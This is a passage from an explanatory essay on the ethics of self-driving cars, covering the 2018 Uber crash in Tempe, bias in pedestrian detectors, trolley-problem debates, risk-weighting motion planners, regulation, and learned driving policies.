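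At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software registered an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation that needed braking harder than 7 m/s² or a build-up of braking faster than 5 m/s³. Uber had programmed a one-second delay for emergencies, called action suppression, during which the car did not brake so that the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over. The car did not alert the operator that the delay had begun. After the delay, it would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. Braking could no longer prevent it, so the car sounded an alert, started a plan to slow down gradually, and hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

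Uber told investigators that it had introduced the delay because false alarms might send the car into needless extreme manoeuvres. This was a legitimate concern, and it corresponds to C_f in the braking rule. Of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode, 25 were rear-end collisions in which another vehicle hit the test car. The NTSB does not say that false braking caused them, but they show that a car that stops unexpectedly can endanger its own occupants and those of the vehicle behind.

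The delay made sense only if the operator would catch what the car missed. She was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, until about one second before impact. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors.

Uber's decision not to brake hard when braking could only soften a crash is harder to defend. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that immediate braking at 7 m/s², with the faster build-up that Uber later allowed, would have cut the impact speed to about 23 mph. With the build-up limit in force that night, the impact speed would have been about 35 mph, so the limit mattered nearly as much as the delay.

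The Volvo also came with its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber's system disabled whenever it was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed ideal sensors, so a real car might have avoided her less often. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a motorised dummy, and a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

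Uber stopped all its road tests the next day, and Arizona suspended Uber's permission to test a week later. The company closed its Tempe operation in May 2018 and laid off the operator. In December it resumed testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, with two operators in each car and a top speed of 25 mph. Uber agreed to sell the division to Aurora, another self-driving company, in December 2020. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

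### The pedestrians that detectors miss

The software had trouble classifying Herzberg partly because she was pushing a bicycle. Researchers have tested whether detectors also do worse with some groups of people, such as children or people with dark skin.

*Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) is the best-known early test. It used American street images containing 387 people with lighter skin and 100 with darker skin to test eight published models. The models were scored on average precision, which rises when a detector finds people and falls when it makes false detections. A detection counted only if its box overlapped the correct box closely enough. Under a strict overlap test, the models averaged 67.1% for lighter skin and 55.9% for darker skin. Under a looser one, they averaged 92.0% and 91.4%. So the models found both groups about equally well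 but placed the box less accurately around people with darker skin. An inaccurate box could distort the car's estimate of where someone is, but having no box at all is much more serious. The sample was also small, and a model's score for darker skin could be off by 17 percentage points, according to the paper.

In 2023, *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (Li, Chen and colleagues) reported a more alarming result: eight detectors missed dark-skinned pedestrians 7.52 percentage points more often than light-skinned ones. The revised version, published in 2025 as *Bias Behind the Wheel*, found no statistically significant difference, with average miss rates of 29.7% for dark-skinned and 30.2% for light-skinned people. This fits the 2019 result quite well, because Li and colleagues used the looser overlap test, under which the 2019 gap had also nearly vanished. Both studies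 took their skin-tone comparisons from the same driving dataset, so a different dataset could give a different result.

The gap between children and adults survived the revision. Across 8,311 images, the detectors missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults. The difference was statistically significant in 30 of 32 combinations of detector and dataset. Li and colleagues suggest that size is a likely reason, since children take up less of the image and detectors struggle with small objects. The revised averages for day and night are:

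| Group | Missed by day | Missed at night |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Men | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Women | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Light-skinned people | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Dark-skinned people | 27.2% | 44.0% |

Darkness makes detection much worse for everyone and creates a small gap between men and women that is absent by day. The night figures for children are the least certain because the study had labels for only 591 children, compared with 19,524 adults, and few of those children appeared in night images.

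A newer and much larger study, *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025), tested how posture affects detection by running eight detectors on images of 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. With a confidence threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed people seen from the side 3.0 percentage points more often than people facing the car, and 6.3 points more often than people facing away. This is concerning because people seen from the side are often crossing the road. The detectors also missed people with their legs together, who are often standing still, 6.8 points more often than people in a walking pose.

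Unequal treatment can also begin after detection, so a perfect detector would not eliminate it. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) tests AI models that make driving decisions for bias in which pedestrians they yield to. Human drivers are known to show racial and gender bias in this choice.

The detection studies used published research models, which may be much worse than the software in a commercial robotaxi. They also tested those models on single images. A moving car takes many images a second and usually has other sensors, so a 44% miss rate doesn't mean a car would miss 44% of children. But the extra images help less than one might expect, because a child too small to detect in one frame is about as small in the next.

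### Better detectors, lower thresholds and slower cars

Some remedies reduce both kinds of mistake, or make them less harmful. Others only exchange one kind for the other. The miss rates that Khoshkdahan and colleagues measured for two of their detectors illustrate this:

| Confidence threshold | ALFNet misses | Cascade R-CNN misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.2% | 1.2% |
| 0.25 | 34.1% | 5.6% |
| 0.5 | 43.9% | 8.1% |
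| 0.75 | 60.6% | 10.8% |

Lowering the threshold on either detector finds more people, but it also lets through more boxes with nobody in them. The study doesn't report how many, so these figures can't show which threshold would be best for a car. Switching detectors makes a bigger difference. Cascade R-CNN at a threshold of 0.75 misses far fewer people than ALFNet at 0.25.

The threshold also affects pedestrians unequally. With no threshold, ALFNet's miss rate was 3.7 percentage points higher for people seen from the side than for people seen from behind. At a threshold of 0.5, the gap was 10.1 points. When engineers raise the threshold to avoid needless stops, people who tend to get low scores are more likely than others to be missed. Engineers could set a lower threshold for child-sized objects, which seems reasonable near a school, but the car would then brake for more dogs and litter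 bins.

Better detectors don't automatically close the gap between adults and children. In the tests by Li and colleagues, a weak detector called PRNet missed 44.7% of adults and 61.3% of children. Faster R-CNN, one of the best, missed 5.2% of adults and 26.1% of children. It is the safer choice for children, but it still misses them five times as often as adults, so its overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well it protects them.

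More training data, or better use of it, can help. When Wilson and colleagues tripled the weight of darker-skinned people in training, the strict score rose from 53.5% to 58.3% for darker skin and from 59.8% to 63.4% for lighter skin, so most of the gap remained. Khoshkdahan and colleagues got more mixed results from giving a general-purpose detector extra training on pedestrians. At a threshold of 0.75, the gap between standing and walking poses fell from 12.6 to 6.8 points, but the gap between side and back views grew from 7.7 to 11.5. The obvious experiment for children is to train on many more images of them. Li and colleagues varied only the number of adults in their test data, so their study can't show how much this would help.

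Extra sensors can supply information that a camera lacks, especially at night. Uber's car still mislabelled Herzberg even though it had radar, a laser scanner and cameras. Thermal cameras detect body heat, but *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* cites earlier work in which detectors using them performed poorly on new data because their training sets were unbalanced. A new sensor therefore also needs varied training data.

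After the Tempe crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and to allow for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. This may have been the most useful repair, and it needed no new hardware. In the company's own simulation, the updated software recognised Herzberg 88 metres away and braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber also got Volvo's emergency braking to work alongside its own system, partly by changing its radar frequency.

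Removing the one-second delay made the car quicker to brake for real and false hazards alike. Uber shortened the delay in stages before removing it, and reported no increase in false alarms. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, so the result doesn't show that the delay had been unnecessary at 45 mph.

Lower speed makes the problem easier. Braking at 7 m/s², a car needs about 29 metres to stop from 45 mph but only 9 metres from 25 mph. If Uber's car had been doing 25 mph when it registered the danger 22 metres from Herzberg, it could have stopped by braking at about 3 m/s², too gently to count as emergency braking under Uber's definition. A slower car also has more time to gather evidence before it must decide, and it does less harm if it decides wrongly. But its passengers have longer journeys, and on a fast road it may put them at risk from the traffic behind.

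## How a motion planner divides risk among people

After a car detects the people around it, software called the motion planner chooses a trajectory, which is a path for the next few seconds with a speed at each point. A trajectory that lowers the risk for one person often raises it for another, as with the gap the car leaves for a cyclist. The motion planner makes these choices continually, mostly when nothing is going wrong. Public debate has concentrated on the much rarer case of a crash in which somebody has to die and the car determines who.

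### The trolley problem and the Moral Machine

That debate grew out of the trolley problem. *Enter Technico* (Hölzer, 2025) goes back to the philosopher Philippa Foot, who compared a judge with a trolley driver. The judge can prevent riots by having an innocent person executed. The driver of a runaway trolley can steer it away from five people and towards one. Both would kill one person for the sake of others, yet only the driver's choice seems acceptable. Foot explained the difference by arguing that duties not to harm people are stricter than duties to help them. The judge would break a duty not to harm in order to help, whereas the driver will harm someone either way and so may choose the smaller harm.

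Another philosopher, Judith Jarvis Thomson, replaced the driver with a bystander who can pull a switch. A bystander who does nothing harms nobody, so on Foot's account they should leave the switch alone, but Thomson thought they may pull it. She also thought it wrong to push a large man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, although this would also kill one person and save five. In one study, about 90% of people accepted pulling the switch and about 10% accepted pushing the man. Philosophers still disagree about what justifies the difference, and Thomson later gave up the view that the bystander may pull the switch.

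The Moral Machine, an online survey, applied the puzzle to self-driving cars by asking whom a car should save when it can't save everyone. It collected 40 million answers from 233 countries and territories. People tended to favour larger groups, the young and those of high social status, but the survey didn't let them choose equal treatment. Bigman and Gray ran a study with fewer than 1,000 participants that did. With that option, the share who favoured high status fell from 79.7% to 12.7%, and 61.1% wanted the car to treat all ages equally.

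Researchers disagree about whether the preference for larger groups survives this change. Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair report in a book that 81.6% of Bigman and Gray's participants still wanted to save more lives. Hölzer checked the supplementary data and thinks the book reversed the figures and that 81.6% chose equal treatment. If Hölzer is right, even the survey's most intuitive result depends heavily on how the question was asked.

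### What the thought experiment leaves out

Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, argues that trolley cases are a poor guide to building a car. The outcomes in a trolley case are known, whereas a planner has only probabilities. Current systems can't reliably detect age, gender or social status, and they can't always count the people in a group. Applying trolley cases to cars also assumes that a car can change course as safely as a trolley switches tracks, but a car that leaves the road may skid, roll over or hit someone it hadn't detected.

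Another objection is that trolley cases focus on the wrong moments. Krügel and Uhl's *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (2024) argues that cars constantly redistribute risk in everyday traffic, where "hitting the brakes" doesn't avoid the ethical question. The study asked people how a self-driving car should behave in such situations. According to Horasis' *The ethics of autonomous driving*, most respondents understood which position on the road gave the lowest total risk of collision, but they were willing to accept a higher risk, even for themselves, if fewer people would be involved in an accident. A planner that only minimised the chance of a collision would therefore not do what these respondents wanted.

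Paulo and Kirchmair reply that trolley cases are unrealistic on purpose. A philosopher removes the uncertainty from a crash to see which values conflict, much as a chemist purifies a substance to study it. In *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, Kirchmair (2023) adds that even extraordinary situations become likely when millions of cars are on the road. He also points out that replacing certain deaths with probabilities leaves the hard question of what chance of a collision is acceptable for a given expected harm.

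An engineer who started from the Moral Machine would spend time on a choice between a doctor and a burglar, whom no car can tell apart, and would overlook the choice of lane position, which every car makes. But the trolley problem is still useful because it isolates a conflict between reducing total harm and not concentrating it on one person. That conflict remains when the outcomes are small probabilities of death rather than certain deaths.

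### Duties as constraints, outcomes as costs

Philosophers usually distinguish theories that judge an act by its outcomes (consequentialism) from theories that judge it by duties and rules (deontology). Control engineers have a close equivalent of each, because a planner typically looks for the trajectory with the lowest cost among those that satisfy a set of constraints. Constraints work like duties, since the planner rejects any trajectory that breaks one, however good it is in other ways. The cost is closer to a consequentialist judgment because it lets enough of a good outcome make up for some of a bad one.

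A motion planner can treat the gap a car leaves when passing a cyclist as a constraint or as a penalty. A constraint might require at least 1.5 metres, so on a road with room for only 1.4 metres, the car stays behind the cyclist until the road widens. A penalty might instead add one point for every centimetre below 1.5 metres, and one point for every second of delay. The car will then pass at 1.4 metres if waiting would take more than ten seconds. The engineer who chose those penalties has decided that a second of the passenger's time is worth a centimetre of the cyclist's space, perhaps without putting it that way.

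Two constraints can conflict. If a child runs out too close for the car to stop, there may be no trajectory that avoids both the child and an oncoming van. A planner that treats avoiding each collision as an absolute constraint then has no solution. Engineers can replace one of the constraints with a very large penalty, but avoiding that collision is then no longer an absolute duty.

Minimising expected injury can penalise people for taking more care. Menon, in *A White Paper Discussing Ethical Considerations for Autonomous Vehicles*, mentions a car that has to hit one of two motorcyclists and hits the one wearing a helmet, because that rider is likely to be hurt less. Menon also notes that consequentialism takes no account of whether people consented to a risk or who is responsible for it, while a deontological approach needs a rule for every situation the car may meet.

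### Ranking rules in a rulebook

A third method ranks rules by priority. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe one they used on self-driving cars at nuTonomy. Each rule in a rulebook measures how badly an outcome violates some requirement, such as the number of metres driven across a solid line. If the rules are in a single order, the planner prefers the outcome with the smaller violation of the top rule and considers the next rule only if there is a tie.

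A rulebook is a pre-ordered set, which means that two rules can have equal priority or no ranking between them. If two unranked rules favour different outcomes, the rulebook leaves the choice open until someone adds a priority. Censi and colleagues also worked out which changes to a rulebook preserve its existing constraints, so that engineers can, for example, add a local custom without undoing an earlier decision about safety.

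A ranking is easier to discuss than a set of weights. Waymo's school-bus fault came from a wrong priority between staying stopped and keeping out of the bus's way, and a reviewer could spot that kind of mistake in a ranked list. But a ranking doesn't specify how much of one goal to give up for another, which can make it too rigid. If the rule about solid lines ranks above the rule about making progress, the car never passes the broken-down van. Reversing the order makes the car cross a solid line even to save one second, so engineers have to write the exception into the rule itself.

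Ranking safety first creates a similar problem. Every trajectory carries some risk of collision, and two trajectories hardly ever carry exactly the same risk. If the top rule is to minimise that risk, the lower rules, which only break ties, will almost never matter, and the safest plan may be to stay parked. To get anywhere, the car needs a risk threshold below which the lower rules can affect the choice of trajectory.

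### A planner that estimates everyone's risk

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, combine such a limit with weighted costs. Their planner, developed at the Technical University of Munich, repeats four steps:

1. It generates many possible trajectories and estimates the risk that each one creates for every road user, including the people in the car.
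2. It sorts the trajectories into four validity levels. One requirement for the highest level is that the risk stays below a fixed limit, the maximum acceptable risk.
3. It calculates a cost for each trajectory in the highest level that has any.
4. It starts to follow the cheapest one, and after one time step it plans again from the beginning.

Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, or R = p × H. To estimate p, the planner uses a neural network that predicts each road user's most likely path, with a spread of probability around it. The planner then calculates how much of that spread overlaps with the car's own planned positions. This accounts for uncertainty about what people will do next, but the planner calculates no risk for a pedestrian the detector missed.

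Harm runs from 0, for a collision that injures nobody, to 1. The planner first works out how abruptly the collision would change each party's speed:

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × (relative speed of A and B)

m_A and m_B are the two masses. If a 1,500 kg car and a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle collide at a relative speed of 10 metres per second, the cyclist's speed changes by about 9.4 metres per second and the car's by about 0.6. A curve fitted to American crash records converts each change in speed, together with the area of impact, into a probability of serious injury. There are separate curves for people inside vehicles and for unprotected people such as pedestrians. By design, the model excludes age, gender and damage to property.

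The risk of hitting a given person changes over the several seconds of a trajectory. The planner uses the highest value of p × H along the trajectory, because the chances at successive moments are not independent and adding them would count the same danger repeatedly. The car's occupants could be hit by several road users, so when checking the limit, the planner combines the risks from each as 1 − (1 − R₁)(1 − R₂)… For example, risks of 0.01 and 0.02 combine to 0.0298.

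Geisslinger and colleagues illustrate the maximum acceptable risk with a car behind a group of cyclists. Overtaking them would exceed this limit but staying behind would not, so the car stays behind, however late it is. If every available trajectory exceeds the limit, the planner ignores comfort and journey time and considers only risk.

Below the limit, though, risk is one cost among others:

J_total = J_Risk + J_Comfort + J_Mobility

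So the passenger's time can still outweigh some danger to a cyclist, as long as the danger is below the limit. A limit that is too high rules out almost nothing, but if it is too low, ordinary traffic exceeds it and a car that considers only risk may hardly move. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.

### Four ways to count the same risks

The risk cost has four parts. In their formulas, n is the number of road users, Rᵢ is the risk to road user i, and Hᵢ is the harm that person would suffer in a collision.

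- **Average risk:** J_B = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n. This is the utilitarian part, and it treats a unit of risk the same whoever bears it.
- **Equality:** J_E is the average difference between two people's risks, taken over every possible pair. It is zero when everyone faces the same risk.
- **Worst-off:** J_M = (the largest Hᵢ)^γ, with γ at least 1. It looks at the worst injury that anyone could suffer and ignores how likely it is.
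- **Responsibility:** J_R adds up rᵢ × Rᵢ, where rᵢ is between 0 and 1 and is higher for people who are more responsible for the danger.

The planner weights these parts and combines them:

J_Risk = w_B × J_B + w_E × J_E + w_M × J_M − w_B × J_R

The minus sign means the planner gives less weight to risks that people have brought on themselves. The preprint misprints the final J_R as J_B, but the accompanying text makes the intention clear. The preprint also divides the average term by the number of road users but not the responsibility term, which needs correcting. With four road users, someone with an rᵢ of 0.5 would have a net weight of 1/4 − 1/2, which is negative, so the planner would gain by putting that person in more danger. Geisslinger and colleagues say the planner must never do this. Dividing both terms by n solves the problem.

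An example shows how the first two parts can conflict. Suppose the car can choose among trajectories that affect two people, Anna and Ben. The risks in this example are far higher than any real car should accept, which keeps the arithmetic readable.

| Trajectory | Anna's risk | Ben's risk | Average | Difference | Average + difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.030 | 0.040 | 0.070 |
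| 2 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.035 | 0.010 | 0.045 |

The planner chooses trajectory 1 when it uses average risk alone, and trajectory 2 when it adds the equality term at equal weight. Trajectory 2 cuts Ben's risk by two-fifths but quadruples Anna's and raises the total. Whether this is fairer is a moral question, and the answer may depend on facts outside the table, such as whether Anna is the passenger who benefits from the trip.

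The planner prefers trajectory 2 as soon as equality counts for more than a sixth as much as the average. But suppose there is a trajectory 3 on which both people face a risk of 0.05, which is worse for Anna than trajectory 1 and no better for Ben. Its average is 0.050 and its difference is zero, so its sum is 0.050, and a planner that weights equality as highly as the average would prefer it to trajectory 1. This illustrates what philosophers call the levelling-down objection, that a pure concern for equality can count it as an improvement to make one person worse off when nobody gains.

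If the safest person's risk rises by a small amount d, the average goes up by d/n and the equality term goes down by 2d/n. The planner therefore favours levelling down whenever the equality weight is more than half the average weight, for any number of people. With an equality weight between a sixth and a half of the average weight, it would still choose trajectory 2 over trajectory 1 but would not choose trajectory 3 over trajectory 1. This range seems much better than equal weights.

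A different problem with the worst-off term is that it ignores probability. Suppose one trajectory gives a pedestrian a 50% chance of a light knock, with a harm of 0.1, and another gives them a one-in-a-million chance of a terrible injury, with a harm of 0.9. The first risk is 0.05 and the second is practically zero. With equal weights and γ = 1, the average and worst-off terms add up to 0.15 for the first trajectory and 0.90 for the second, so the planner chooses the first unless the risk limit rules it out. Geisslinger and colleagues introduced the exponent γ to reduce the influence of the worst-off term, but it has little effect when the harm is close to 1, and even with γ = 10 the planner makes the same choice.

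### Should careless people count for less?

The responsibility term is the most controversial of the four. Geisslinger and colleagues consider three sources of responsibility. The first is breaking traffic rules. The planner calculates the area that each person could reach by moving legally, and if a collision would happen outside it, that person bears some responsibility. The second is mass and speed. Drivers bring more danger to the road than pedestrians do, so motorised road users get a small amount of responsibility however well they behave. The third is room for action, as when a driver who could have kept a greater distance runs into the car in front.

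There is a reasonable case for this, because people who follow the rules have a claim not to be endangered by people who don't. In Bigman and Gray's study, 53.1% of participants preferred to spare those who obeyed the rules even when they could choose equal treatment. Geisslinger and colleagues also worry that pedestrians will step in front of self-driving cars on purpose, knowing the cars will stop.

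A planner that weights risk by responsibility detects only how a person moves, not why. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that a pedestrian who runs into the road may be careless or may be running from an attacker. Small children who break traffic rules are not to blame in any ordinary sense, and they are the people detectors most often miss. Elaine Herzberg was crossing away from a crosswalk when Uber's test car killed her in Tempe, so a responsibility term might have reduced the weight given to her risk. Few drivers would think it right to brake a little less for jaywalkers, even if jaywalkers make them angry. The argument for giving heavier vehicles more responsibility seems stronger, since the planner can estimate mass and speed without inferring anyone's motives.

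### What happened in 2,000 simulations

Geisslinger and colleagues compared their ethical planner with two others in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some recorded on real roads and some designed to be dangerous. A "selfish" planner minimised only the risk to its own car, and a "standard" one ignored risk. The ethical planner used equal weights. The researchers left out the responsibility term because the other road users followed fixed paths and didn't react to the car.

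Most risks were close to zero under all three planners, so the comparison focused on the 100 highest values for each group of road users. Both planners that considered risk did better than the standard one. The ethical planner exposed the car's occupants to about as much risk as the selfish planner, but exposed other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to significantly less. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than the car's occupants because a collision injures them more.

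These results are encouraging but fairly weak. The study measured risk with the same formulas that the ethical planner minimised, so we would expect that planner to score well. The injuries in the simulated crashes are a more independent test. They mostly showed the same pattern, but the total harm to pedestrians and cyclists was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents. Under either explanation, it is uncertain how much the planner would protect the people it is most meant to help.

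TUM said in its 2023 announcement of the work that it would next test the software on the road with its research vehicle EDGAR. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025), by other researchers, adapts the average, equality and worst-off terms as costs for training a driving policy.

The published criticism came from philosophy and law. In *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) objected that some of the principles had been taken out of context and could directly oppose each other. The example of Anna and Ben shows that the principles can oppose each other, but this isn't necessarily a fault. Geisslinger and colleagues chose several principles because they thought no single one was adequate, and people's own moral principles conflict too. The difficulty is that a weighted sum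 settles every conflict according to the weights, so choosing the weights is a moral judgement, and choosing equal weights is as much a moral judgement as choosing any others.

### The view from the other vehicle

A collision can look likely to one driver and unlikely to another. Suppose a self-driving car overtakes a slower vehicle through its blind spot and then cuts in ahead. The self-driving car has tracked the other vehicle throughout and has determined that the gap is sufficient, but the other driver sees a car appear suddenly. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) argue in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* that planners should consider both points of view.

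Geisslinger's planner allows for a collision that hurts a cyclist more than a driver, since its harm formula depends on mass and on whether the person is protected. The criticism that it assumes the same risk for both parties is therefore only partly right. The planner does leave out how well the other person can predict the car.

Tolksdorf and colleagues calculate two risks for each encounter, one from the car's side and one from the other road user's. They compare three planners: an egoistic one that minimises the average risk from the car's side, an altruistic one that minimises the average risk from the other road user's side, and a collective one that minimises the mean of the two. All three are also designed to keep the car to its route and speed. The collective cost is close to Geisslinger's average term, without additional terms for equality or for the worst-off.

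The team ran 683 scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 where traffic merges and 65 recorded on an American highway. They ran each scenario once with the egoistic planner and three times each with the collective and altruistic planners, assuming in turn that other road users could predict the car well, moderately or badly. In one junction scenario, the egoistic car turned left before an approaching vehicle arrived, while the collective and altruistic cars let it go first.

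Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective planner increased the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. These percentages have different baselines, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the net change in risk. But the combined risk was equal or lower with the collective planner in every comparison, so the increase in the car's risk never exceeded the total reduction for others.

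The altruistic planner did worst overall. It put the car in considerably more danger than the collective planner did, without making other people consistently much safer. This result challenges the view that an ethical car should always sacrifice its passengers.

Taking other people into account didn't always slow the car down. In one merging scenario, the collective car accelerated into a narrow gap when others could predict it well, and waited for a larger gap when they couldn't. Across the merging scenarios, it travelled slightly further on average than the egoistic car when others could predict it well or moderately well, and slightly less far when they couldn't.

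The main weakness is that nobody yet has a good model of what other road users expect a self-driving car to do. Tolksdorf and colleagues set the level of uncertainty by hand and used the same level for every road user in a scenario. The simulated vehicles also never reacted to the car, although a driver surprised by a car cutting in may brake or swerve. The study makes a good case for estimating how predictable the car is, but its percentages aren't reliable forecasts for real roads.

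### Who sets the weights

Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights and the maximum acceptable risk open. They think road users should set these values by some kind of social consensus, informed by studies of what people prefer, and that the values may differ between countries or even individuals.

If each passenger chose the weights, many cars might behave much like the selfish planner. Passengers have a reason to prefer a car that protects them whatever the risk to others, and manufacturers have a reason to sell them one.

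Manufacturers have taken different positions. Kirchmair cites a Mercedes representative who said the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants' safety ahead of that of others, such as pedestrians. Menon and Alexander report that Google's stated priority was to avoid hitting unprotected road users. A pedestrian's safety shouldn't depend on which company's car is approaching. Kirchmair argues that companies and private individuals have no right to make such life-and-death decisions in advance, and that the state must make them because the European Convention on Human Rights obliges it to protect life.

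Surveys could help the state to decide, and *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (2024) defends a role for them in regulation. The questions would have to be about choices that planners really make. For example, a survey could ask how much extra risk a passenger should accept to halve a cyclist's risk. The answer would correspond directly to a weight that an engineer could program, unlike an answer about whether the car should save a doctor or a burglar. People may still find the question about risk hard to answer consistently.

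### German, UN and European rules

Germany was the first country to regulate self-driving cars comprehensively. A government ethics commission reported in 2017, and an Autonomous Driving Act followed in July 2021. The commission said that introducing automated driving may be an ethical duty if it prevents enough harm. For unavoidable accidents, it forbade distinguishing between people by personal features such as age or gender. It also forbade offsetting victims against one another, but accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.

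The Act requires a self-driving car to have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

1. It is designed to avoid and reduce harm.
2. If harm to one legal interest or another is unavoidable, it takes their importance into account and gives human life the highest priority.
3. If harm to human life is unavoidable whatever the car does, it doesn't weigh lives by personal characteristics.

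The third condition rules out much of what the Moral Machine experiment covered, but leaves open whether a car may steer towards one person to save five. Kirchmair considers this the Act's main failing, and thinks the state's duty to protect life may even require the state to take the number of lives at stake into account.

UN Regulation R157, which covers automated lane keeping at SAE level 3 and is binding in the EU, comes closer to an answer. As Hölzer explains, it allows a car to swerve in an emergency only if swerving is at least as safe for its occupants and for other road users as braking, doesn't cause a collision with anyone in the new path, and doesn't force another vehicle in the target lane to brake unmanageably hard. On a plain reading, a car under this regulation may not swerve into one person to save five. This is a constraint that can't be traded for lower risk elsewhere,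 so a planner that used only the average risk could break it.

Hölzer concludes that braking should be the default in any imminent crash, because swerving adds dangers that the car can't estimate well. This seems sensible, at least until cars can predict the results of swerving much better. The car must still divide risk, however, since a hard stop endangers the people behind it. The default also doesn't cover the ordinary driving that Krügel and Uhl are concerned with, in which the car chooses its lane position and nobody is about to crash.

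The European Commission's expert group addressed that wider problem in 2020 with 20 non-binding recommendations on road safety, privacy, fairness, explainability and responsibility. Geisslinger and colleagues designed their planner to follow them. They report that the group treats dilemmas as an extreme case of ordinary risk management and wants manufacturers to apply shared ethical principles to both. The group also wants pedestrians and cyclists to have a similar level of protection to other road users.

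None of these rules specifies a weight or a maximum acceptable risk. Suppose Ben, in the earlier example, is a cyclist and Anna is the car's passenger. Trajectory 1 has the lower total risk, which fits the German Act's requirement to reduce harm. Trajectory 2 gives the cyclist protection closer to the passenger's, which fits the European recommendation. A manufacturer could defend either one, but it would still have to give whoever approves the car a justification for the transfer of risk.

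## When behaviour is learned and nobody writes the rule

Geisslinger's planner has weights that an engineer chose and a regulator can question. A learned policy may contain no such numbers, because its trade-off between a cyclist's safety and a passenger's time comes from training. Engineers still make moral choices when they pick examples, set rewards or decide which language model to build on.

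### Copying human drivers

In imitation learning, engineers record people doing a task and train a program to do the same. For driving, the method is roughly this:

1. Record what the car's sensors detect at each moment and what the driver does with the wheel and pedals.
2. Show the program a recorded scene and have it predict the driver's action.
3. Measure how far the prediction is from the real action, and adjust the program slightly to reduce the difference.
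4. Repeat this for millions of recorded moments.

A self-driving program can learn how much room to give a cyclist from recordings of human drivers, without anyone writing a rule. Someone still decides whose driving to record, and the program copies what those drivers do, including things they wouldn't defend. If most of them roll through stop signs, the car will probably do so too. Engineers can remove the clips they disapprove of, but to choose those clips they need a standard of good driving, which is part of the specification they hoped to avoid writing.

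Copying can also produce behaviour that no driver showed. Suppose a box is in the middle of a wide road, and half the drivers pass one metre to its left and half pass one metre to its right. A program that minimises the average squared error will predict the mean of the two paths, which runs straight into the box. Engineers can avoid this by having the program predict several options, but the car still has to choose one. Good drivers also get into few near-collisions, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of how to recover from one.

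### Scoring a car's behaviour

In reinforcement learning, the method behind the AI Clinician, the moral choice is in the scores. A driving program usually earns them by trying out actions in a simulator. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, trained simulated cars in city traffic with these:

| Event | Score |
|---|---|
| Reaching the destination | +25 |
| Hitting another vehicle | −10 |
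| Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist | −15 |
| Leaving the road | −15 |

The car also earned small rewards for making progress and keeping to a desired speed, and lost points for jerky driving.

Hitting a pedestrian therefore carries the same penalty as leaving the road. The scores also imply a trade-off that nobody wrote down. A car that never sets off scores 0. A car that sets off and has a probability p of hitting a pedestrian, but otherwise arrives, has an expected score of 25 × (1 − p) − 15 × p, or 25 − 40p, which is above zero whenever p is below 62.5%. On these scores alone, a 60% chance of hitting somebody is better than never arriving. The real choice is usually between arriving sooner and arriving later, so a car trained this way would not be nearly so reckless. Still, two harmless-looking scores imply a rule that permits a 60% chance of hitting a pedestrian, which no engineer would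 approve.

### An "ethical" policy and a "selfish" one

In addition to using those scores, Li and Okhrin calculated a separate cost for risk and set a limit on it. Their "ethical" cost combines the average, equality and worst-off terms from Geisslinger's planner, with equal weights and no responsibility term. Their "selfish" cost includes only the risk to the car.

Training looks for the policy with the highest expected reward, J, whose expected total cost, D, stays within a limit, η. To do this, the program adjusts the policy to increase

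J − λ × (D − η)

and adjusts λ at the same time. When the cost is over the limit, λ rises and risk counts for more. When the cost is under the limit, λ falls towards zero and the policy can concentrate on driving efficiently. One difficulty is that dangerous moments are rare, so the cost is close to zero most of the time and there is little to learn from. The training therefore goes back to the most surprising moments more often than to ordinary ones.

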